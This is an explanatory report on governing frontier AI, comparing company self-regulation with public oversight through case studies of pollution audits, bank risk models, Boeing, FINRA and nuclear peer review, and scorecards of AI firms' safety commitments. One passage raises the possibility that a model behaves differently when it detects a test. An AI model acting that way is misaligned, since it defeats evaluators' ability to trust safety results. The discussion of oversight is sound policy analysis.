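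One principle of the Machina Carta is headed "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable", according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). An unsigned report on the website Freedom Bunker quotes the document as stating that "technical power confers no right to govern". According to the same report, red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. The National quotes another passage, under which developers and the businesses that deploy their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

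The principles are not binding. The Ditchley Foundation says their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and Thesis9 notes that they carry no penalties and no body checks whether companies follow them. The companies helped draft them, but according to Freedom Bunker none has formally signed. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone". Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that he also praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation".

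A company can easily agree that technical power confers no right to govern, because it can still decide every release and maintain that selling a product isn't governing. The passage on red lines is more useful because it names particular dangers and gives states a part in setting the limits. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but nobody yet knows whether it would contain any such limits. The principles were drafted at private, invitation-only meetings, so the public had no vote on them.

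### Knowledge, speed and rules that age

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, attended the September meeting. According to Freedom Bunker, he opposed a coordinated pause and argued that each company should be responsible for deploying its models safely. A pause would cost Nvidia money, because it sells the chips that much of the industry uses to train its models. There is still a good argument for his position. The company that built a model is best placed to find and fix its faults, and if several institutions share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked.

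But a company can be fully responsible for safety without having final authority over the standard, just as drivers are responsible for driving safely but do not set the speed limit. Huang reportedly told Ezra Klein a few days later that if labs can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". Unless he expects labs to close themselves, someone outside them must be able to decide that their models can't be made safe and shut them down.

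Companies also have more experience judging risks than most officials do. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. In one of them, Microsoft refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis doesn't say how many other cases ended in refusal, so the total is better evidence that Microsoft has a working procedure than that the procedure is strict.

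Gadinis goes further and says that the European Union's AI Act copied the firms' own system "almost intact". That is an overstatement, because much of the Act adapts older European law on product safety. Even where lawmakers borrowed a procedure, they did not have to accept the companies' view of how much danger is tolerable.

Companies' speed is a better argument for letting them control the tests than for letting them set the acceptable level of risk. A test of a model's hacking ability may be out of date within months, and a company can replace it in a week. The number of deaths that a society will risk for a given benefit doesn't need revising with every new model. A legislature could set that limit slowly and let a faster body choose the tests.

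Detailed rules can also preserve mistakes. The AI Act presumes that a model may pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful only as a first filter. If developers learn to build the same capability with a tenth of the computing, a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models.

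A law would go out of date more slowly if it limited the risk itself and let companies decide how to stay below the limit. This would also reward companies for inventing cheaper safeguards. But officials would have to check whether each company's risk estimate is sound, and might have to make their own, so governments would need more of the expert officials that critics say they lack. Company standards avoid the problem of slow amendment, but a company under commercial pressure can loosen its standard as quickly as it can improve it.

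### Whom would the regulator answer to?

Donald Trump wants AI companies to police themselves, subject to his authority. Two weeks before the White House accord, he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis takes that post as a warning about any new federal agency. He writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. An official with power to block models could therefore be fired for blocking the wrong company's model, or for refusing to block one.

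The lack of an AI regulator gives companies little protection from political punishment or favouritism. The June order against Anthropic's models relied only on export controls. A president can already use these controls and government contracts to punish or favour a developer. A safety statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could leave less room for favouritism than there is now, if it also limited the use of those powers.

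Gadinis argues that companies' internal procedures lack credibility because no independent party checks that they were followed, and he cites the failure of OpenAI's non-profit board to control its chief executive. He does not conclude that companies should have final authority. He proposes that an independent board issue a written standard and that auditors verify that each developer meets it.

His model is international accounting. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a standards committee in London, which he describes as a club for its first 25 years. America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments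 to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

This history is better evidence that a standards board can be independent of industry than that it can be independent of government. The accounting club reformed because a public regulator could withhold recognition, and its standards bind companies because public authorities require them. Gadinis himself says the SEC now answers to the White House, so a president could still put pressure on an AI board by threatening to withdraw recognition, although that would be slower and more visible than firing an official.

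Accounting also differs from AI safety in that investors who dislike what a company reports under an accounting board's rules can sell their shares, whereas people at risk from an epidemic have no comparable way to escape. An AI board could write rules for testing and record-keeping based on its expertise. But choosing the acceptable chance of a disaster is a value judgement made for the public, so the board would need a mandate from a legislature to make it.

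### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He pointed out that a government can do things for an industry that the firms cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or fixing prices. A few firms may each gain millions from a favourable rule, so they will pay to get it, while each consumer loses a few dollars and has little reason to find out about the rule. Politicians need votes and money, so they listen to whoever supplies them. One of Stigler's examples was the federal board that regulated airlines, which had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

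Later economists found the theory too simple. Sam Peltzman argued in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) that a politician who gives an industry everything will lose other supporters, so the industry usually gets only part of what it wants. Congress then deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, over the objections of many of the firms that regulation had protected. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars diagnose capture too easily, since a rule that suits an industry may also suit the public. It calls for evidence that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. It also distinguishes capture so severe that the public would be better off with no regulation from milder capture, where the regulator still does more good than harm.

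Frontier AI has the features that worried Stigler, since a few companies have enormous sums at stake in technical rules that most voters will never read. Self-regulation gives these companies the lenient standard they would otherwise have to lobby for, although people often cite the risk of regulatory capture as a reason to leave the standard to them. In the earlier example, a fully captured regulator is as lenient as the company, so the public would not get a stricter standard by preferring the company.

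Stigler's argument does offer a better reason to prefer self-regulation, which is that a captured regulator has legal force. It can shut out rivals, and its approval may reassure people who would have distrusted a company's word. Even an honest licensing system can protect incumbents. An audit costing $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $200 million. Revenue thresholds like those in the American bills would spare small companies this cost, but would also miss some dangerous models. Large companies that agree on a private standard may also raise costs for newcomers, particularly if customers or insurers require it.

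A weak public regulator is the easiest to capture. Without tests of its own, it depends on what the companies tell it, and staff who expect to work for those companies later have reason not to offend them. Better pay, independent testing and waiting periods before officials can join the industry would help. *Tripartism* (1991), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes a further safeguard, giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator and the same right to act on it. Because companies might capture that group too, other groups should be able to compete for its place. In frontier AI, such a group would have to see confidential results about weapons and network attacks, so the government would probably insist on vetting the group's members and could use the vetting to exclude its own critics.

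## Experiments and case histories from other industries

For decades, governments have regulated pollution, bank lending, aircraft, stockbrokers and nuclear reactors partly through reports from the companies, or from auditors the companies choose and pay. Researchers and official investigators have had time to check whether the reports were accurate.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures what leaves the drains and chimneys, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to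 do properly at a typical textile factory, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the board's help. The researchers randomly put 233 of the 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audit by private firms under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the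 most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported a plant as within the limit in about 29% of their readings.

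Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, which is about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where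 the reading was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The average is also sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, or whether central payment works by itself, because every plant in the new system got all the changes: the assigned auditor, the higher flat fee from a central fund, the repeat checks and, later, the accuracy bonus. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, but this is weaker evidence because it is a comparison over time that the researchers did not randomise. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. If plants could still choose their auditor,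 a reputation for leniency would remain valuable whoever paid, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checked could still take a bribe.

The new system also left final authority with the board, which kept the same limits and penalties. The board had already used those penalties, cutting off water or electricity at least once to about one plant in ten in the previous year. The new system gave it information it could act on. If the board could only have published the results, the plants would probably have had less reason to clean up.

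The White House accord's external auditors look more like Gujarat's old system, since each AI company will hire its own.

### German banks and their own risk models

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Under the older rules, every loan in a broad category needed the same amount of capital, so a bank could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in each category. Basel II, an international agreement introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models and hold less capital for loans with lower estimates.

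Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the results in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the approach. These were generally the largest banks. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to determine capital, so the banks moved their loans to the new system in batches over several years. During that time, the banks estimated the chance that a borrower would default within a year for all their corporate loans, but the estimates affected capital only for the loans that had already moved.

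This provided a comparison group. Some firms borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under the new system and the other not yet moved to it. Both banks were predicting the same event, because a firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. Yet estimates of default risk were 22 to 29% lower for the loans where those estimates determined the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, a gap of that size lowered the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

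Banks understated risk most where they had most to gain. Under the Basel formula, a small reduction in the estimated default rate saves the most capital on loans that already look safe. For the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average predicted default rate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than better-funded banks for the same borrower. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required against the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

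The researchers didn't assign loans to the new system at random. Banks tended to start with the loans they had the best models for, but that should have made those estimates more accurate. A more innocent explanation is that a bank whose model is too optimistic about a borrower will offer the best terms and win the loan. Behn and colleagues accept that this may also have happened, but doubt that it fully explains the results, because the banks charged at least as much interest on the loans they reported as safer. However, they had to infer interest rates from other records, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

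The supervisors could refuse any model, and they delayed many. But they had hundreds of models to examine, looked at them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. The extra error was also hard to spot because it was in loans made after the reform, which had no earlier estimate for comparison. Banks did not lower their estimates when existing loans moved to the new system, a change supervisors would have noticed.

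The data from German banks provide a rare measurement of how far a company's risk estimate shifts when a high estimate costs it money. Nobody has measured this in AI, but an AI company whose framework demands costly safeguards above a certain test score has a similar incentive to find low risk. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, since banks would have adapted to those too. They favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. The later Basel III agreement moved in that direction by limiting how far a bank's own models could reduce its required capital. This resembles the arrangement in the earlier worked example, where the company chooses freely above a public minimum.

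### Boeing employees acting for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an aircraft design before American airlines can fly it. The agency has far too few engineers to check every part, so the law lets it appoint manufacturers' employees to do some of the checks for it. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but from 2009 it authorised a unit inside Boeing, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, and let the company choose and manage the unit's members. At the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. Critics said this delegation created a conflict of interest, Good Morning America reported.

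The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had wanted the MAX to handle so much like older 737s that pilots would not need new simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots did need that training.

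The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to Good Morning America, the committee's staff concluded that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety and played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no record that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

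The FAA also made poor use of the information it had. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash and European regulators followed. The United States waited until the third day, although the FAA had the legal power to act sooner and knew more about the aircraft than the foreign regulators did.

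The committee's Democratic majority wrote its report, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. Other inquiries were less critical of delegation. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that FAA engineers had not known enough about MCAS to judge it. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department found in January 2020 that delegation was sound and had contributed to aviation's safety record. The FAA's head at the time told Congress that the system was "not broken". Boeing said it had learned many hard lessons and had cooperated with the House committee, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

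The defence of delegation has some merit. Flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers, and no inquiry proposed that government staff do all the work. Delegation was useful because the engineers worked to detailed public standards and the FAA could demand their test data. The 737 MAX crashes showed how much it also depended on engineers being able to report problems to the FAA without fearing for their careers.

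Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and company managers face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, such as details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. The FAA cannot delegate decisions on critical new design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency had already allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors. It also required simulator training for pilots.

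The new law did not remove the pressure entirely. In 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against authorised employees, but that managers could still punish them through pay and layoff rankings. The FAA had meanwhile taken back the final safety inspection of each new MAX before delivery. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume these inspections in alternate weeks.

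### Stockbrokers who regulate each other

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms, and at least one proposed AI standards body would copy its design. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA had more than 3,300 member firms in 2022, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Securities Regulation* (2024). It writes rules for them, inspects them and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law. The firms pay for this through fees based on their income, staff and trading. Industry representatives sit on FINRA's board, but public members outnumber them.

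FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty, partly for giving customers false information. Disputed cases go to a panel that normally includes two people from the industry. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which supervises FINRA, and finally to a federal court.

The SEC also has final authority over FINRA's rules. It approves or rejects each rule that FINRA proposes, and can change existing ones. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business before any public body had ruled on it.

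This authority has mattered in practice. In 1994 two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, studied published prices for 100 stocks on the Nasdaq stock market and found that dealers hardly ever quoted odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of them. The habit kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, which the dealers influenced heavily, had not stopped it. After an investigation, the SEC made the organisation separate its regulatory arm from the market it ran and give the public more seats on its boards.

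The rest of the record is mixed. Neither FINRA nor the SEC caught Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, before his fraud collapsed in 2008, although the SEC had received detailed complaints about him for years. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of the offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of them found another in the industry within a year. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records. Nobody knows whether a government agency doing FINRA's job would have done better.

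Supervising a self-regulator is also slow work. InvestmentNews' *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight* (2012) reports that GAO wanted the SEC to look at executives' pay and FINRA to check whether its rules were working. Three years later the SEC still had no specific goals for improving its supervision, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC urged to beef up FINRA oversight* (2015). GAO again called for tighter oversight in 2021, after examining 69 of the SEC's reviews and finding them not rigorous enough, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra* (2021). In 2022 the SEC adopted measures based on results.

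GAO gives a more favourable picture for 2021 to 2023, when the SEC opened 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes, nine of which covered how openly FINRA governs itself. But the SEC could not assess one of its new goals, that FINRA fix serious problems on time, because its reviews in the 2023 fiscal year had produced no finding serious enough to count. This could mean that FINRA was doing well or the SEC was not looking hard enough. The public can't check, because the SEC had GAO remove the details of its inspectors' findings.

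### Nuclear power's private grades

The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania hurt every American utility that owned a reactor, including those that ran theirs well. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant, watching people work and reading records. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

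INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives, who have heard them at closed meetings in front of their peers. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the embarrassment of a poor grade as one of INPO's main sources of power. INPO also has financial leverage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities jointly own and that covers damage to their plants. The insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

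INPO cannot close a reactor, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can. The NRC licenses every reactor and stations its own inspectors at each plant. Rees calls it the "gorilla in the closet" because utilities that ignore INPO know that the NRC may act. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised management for years without enough improvement. In March 1987 the NRC found that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's top executives left.

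Confidentiality helps reviewers be blunt. The NRC can read INPO's reports, but when a public-interest group sued for copies, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could keep them secret. The court reasoned partly that companies might stop volunteering information if the government released it. As a result, nobody outside the industry and the NRC can tell whether INPO grades too generously.

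American reactors did improve. They ran at less than 60% of capacity in 1980 and at about 90% from the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became rare. INPO deserves some of the credit, but it is impossible to say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and competition in electricity markets later gave many owners a strong financial reason to avoid breakdowns.

INPO and the NRC have also failed together. Both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to a delay of about six weeks. Its inspector general concluded that the NRC had agreed largely to spare the owner expense.

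### How far the lessons carry over to AI

In all of these industries, a public authority could overrule the companies, though it sometimes failed to. The authority also had something fairly definite to check, though it didn't always do so. Frontier AI differs from these industries in several ways.

| Industry | What a second inspector can check | How many firms | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
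| Gujarat factories | Pollution at the same outlet, days later | 473 plants in the experiment | Neighbours |
| German banks | Whether borrowers default within a year | 45 using their own models | Depositors and taxpayers |
| Large airliners | Tests and calculations against written standards | Two dominant makers | Passengers and crew |
| Stockbrokers | Records of trades and advice | More than 3,300 | Customers |
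| Nuclear reactors | Equipment, records and staff at work | A few dozen utilities at most | Neighbours and plant owners |
| Frontier AI | Scores on tests whose link to real harm is uncertain | A handful | Potentially anyone |

Repeat checks work in Gujarat because two competent teams measuring the same drain should get similar numbers. An outside team could likewise rerun an AI company's test on the same model with the same settings. In the earlier example of a company whose model attacks 20 practice networks, the team might repeat four of the attacks, chosen at random. That would discourage a company from inventing a result or reporting only its best run. It would be less useful for judging what the results mean, because it would not show whether 10 break-ins is a sensible threshold or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

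Behn and colleagues could use thousands of loan defaults to show that banks' risk estimates were too low. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted epidemics. A company that put the chance of such a disaster at 1 in 100,000 when it was really 1 in 10,000 would probably see no evidence of its mistake before a disaster happened. This is a reason to prefer simple limits on capability to standards that depend on a company's own risk estimate, even though simple limits will sometimes hold back a safe model.

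Because there are only a few frontier AI developers, a regulator could afford to place permanent inspectors in each one, as the NRC does at reactors. But the small number would also make manipulated results harder to detect. Duflo and colleagues found the suspicious cluster of readings just below the legal limit by comparing hundreds of plants. If one AI company reports a score just below its threshold, that could easily be chance. An auditor with only four or five possible clients also has more to lose by offending one of them, so having a third party assign auditors could matter more than it did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it would with AI companies.

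Peer review would be harder for AI companies to copy. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so they could show everything to an engineer from another company without losing customers to it. An OpenAI engineer reviewing Anthropic's unreleased model would learn a direct rival's secrets. The AI companies would have to either hide a good deal from the reviewers or use people who had left the industry, whose knowledge would soon be out of date.

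A regulator's threats can also be weaker when an industry has only a few companies. FINRA can expel one brokerage among thousands and investors will hardly notice. Grounding the MAX hurt airlines around the world, because only one other company makes comparable aircraft in large numbers. Officials who regard an AI company as essential to competing with China would similarly find it hard to stop that company.

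Another obstacle is how quickly AI companies can replace their models. Boeing took more than five years from launching the MAX to having it certified, and INPO can visit a reactor every two years because the reactor will still be in use. An AI company might replace a model before even a six-month review was finished. Outside reviewers could instead concentrate on how the company tests, reports and makes decisions, which changes more slowly. INPO does much the same when it watches how a plant's staff work. But a good grade for the company would not make each new model safe, so somebody would still have to check the most dangerous capabilities before release.

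The MAX also shows the risk of letting a company decide which updates matter. Boeing presented it as a version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s, and the FAA concentrated on what had changed, depending on Boeing to tell it which changes were important. AI companies update their models frequently, and a rule that exempted minor updates would give them a reason to call a major one minor. Testing every version for a short list of dangerous capabilities would remove much of their discretion over what counts as minor.

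If the AI industry relied on insurance to keep companies careful, the difference from nuclear power that would worry me most is who pays for a disaster. A reactor meltdown destroys an asset worth billions of dollars, so an insurer that covers only the plant still has a strong interest in preventing one. American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of harm to the public, and after a serious accident at any plant they could owe more than $150 million per reactor. An AI model that helps someone start an epidemic is undamaged afterwards, and the company could go on selling it. Unless the law made AI companies pay for harm to strangers, their insurers would have little reason to care about a bad safety grade.

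## Studies of whether AI companies keep their own safety promises

Engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's figures by measuring the same chimney again, but researchers who study AI companies' safety promises rarely get inside the companies. Most therefore compare what a company promised with what it later published. This comparison can show whether the company has given the public any evidence of keeping its word, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company did in private.

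### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House did not set up a system to check whether companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from public documents whether companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A company scored a point only if its documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.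 For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. To score, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection did.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
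|---|---|---|
| Have people attack models to find faults ("red-teaming") | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every kind of risk listed |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a government institute access to their models |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
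| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither scored automatically |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All described capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Vague wording made this hard to judge |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two averages because they give Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another, but the score is the lowest either way. Companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail. That reason doesn't excuse their low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since a reward works only if people know about it.

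A zero usually means that a company published no adequate evidence, so it may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything to the public. The scores can also overstate what a company has done. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Two researchers scored every company separately and at first disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, partly because the commitments were vague.

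Companies could use the same vagueness when they judged themselves. Salesforce claimed credit for paying people to report security flaws, without saying whether its AI systems were covered. Meta counted its public documents about its models as "information sharing". More usefully, Anthropic published a page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done, which at least gives outsiders specific claims to dispute.

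The study can't establish that the commitments changed any company's behaviour. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average and those that signed in September scored 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments set specific goals, suit each company's role, and require each company to report publicly on what it did, perhaps six months after signing.

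### The Seoul commitments and what companies published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. By spring 2026, 12 of the 20 had published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It places the other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, in neither group, so at least six companies, and probably eight, had missed the deadline by more than a year. Inflection's failure matters less because its founders had left for Microsoft before the summit and it was no longer competing to build the most capable models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are serious competitors, never signed.

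Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, measures them against a limit and reduces them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. Scores range from 0% (the company doesn't mention the criterion) to 100%, and a firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of most criteria, another did those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

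Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI got 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework that combined the best provision any company had written for each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors' provisions.

Anthropic's framework, the version in force before February 2026, had some large gaps:

- It did not state how likely a disaster of a given size would have to be before Anthropic considered the risk too high. None of the other frameworks did either.
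- It described safeguards in detail for less capable models, but gave only broad aims for the next level and left the one after that largely undefined.
- It provided for a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, which would not cover whether the safeguards worked.
- It left the final decision to the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

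None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The criteria adapt practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so a score of 34% is less poor than it looks. They score only what companies write, so a company that wrote excellent promises and ignored them would outscore a careful company that wrote little down. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third, and they publish the reasoning behind every score.

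The choice of criteria can change the ranking. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. Meta had described in more detail how a disaster might unfold and how it would monitor released models, but it did worse on scorecards that also counted safety research and other conduct.

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their policies. In the December 2025 edition, the highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. Companies have reason to question the institute's choice of criteria because of its campaigning, but SaferAI's narrower method also produced low marks.

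The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies that disclose little, so only part of the fall came from companies becoming more secretive. IBM, which is not on the list of companies with a frontier safety framework, scored highest, with 95.

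### Companies that revised their own standards

xAI was one of two companies that revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks. It released the model without the usual report of test results, although it had promised to share those results. The final framework, published in August, dropped the testing commitment and the thresholds, and said that xAI "may" notify law enforcement.

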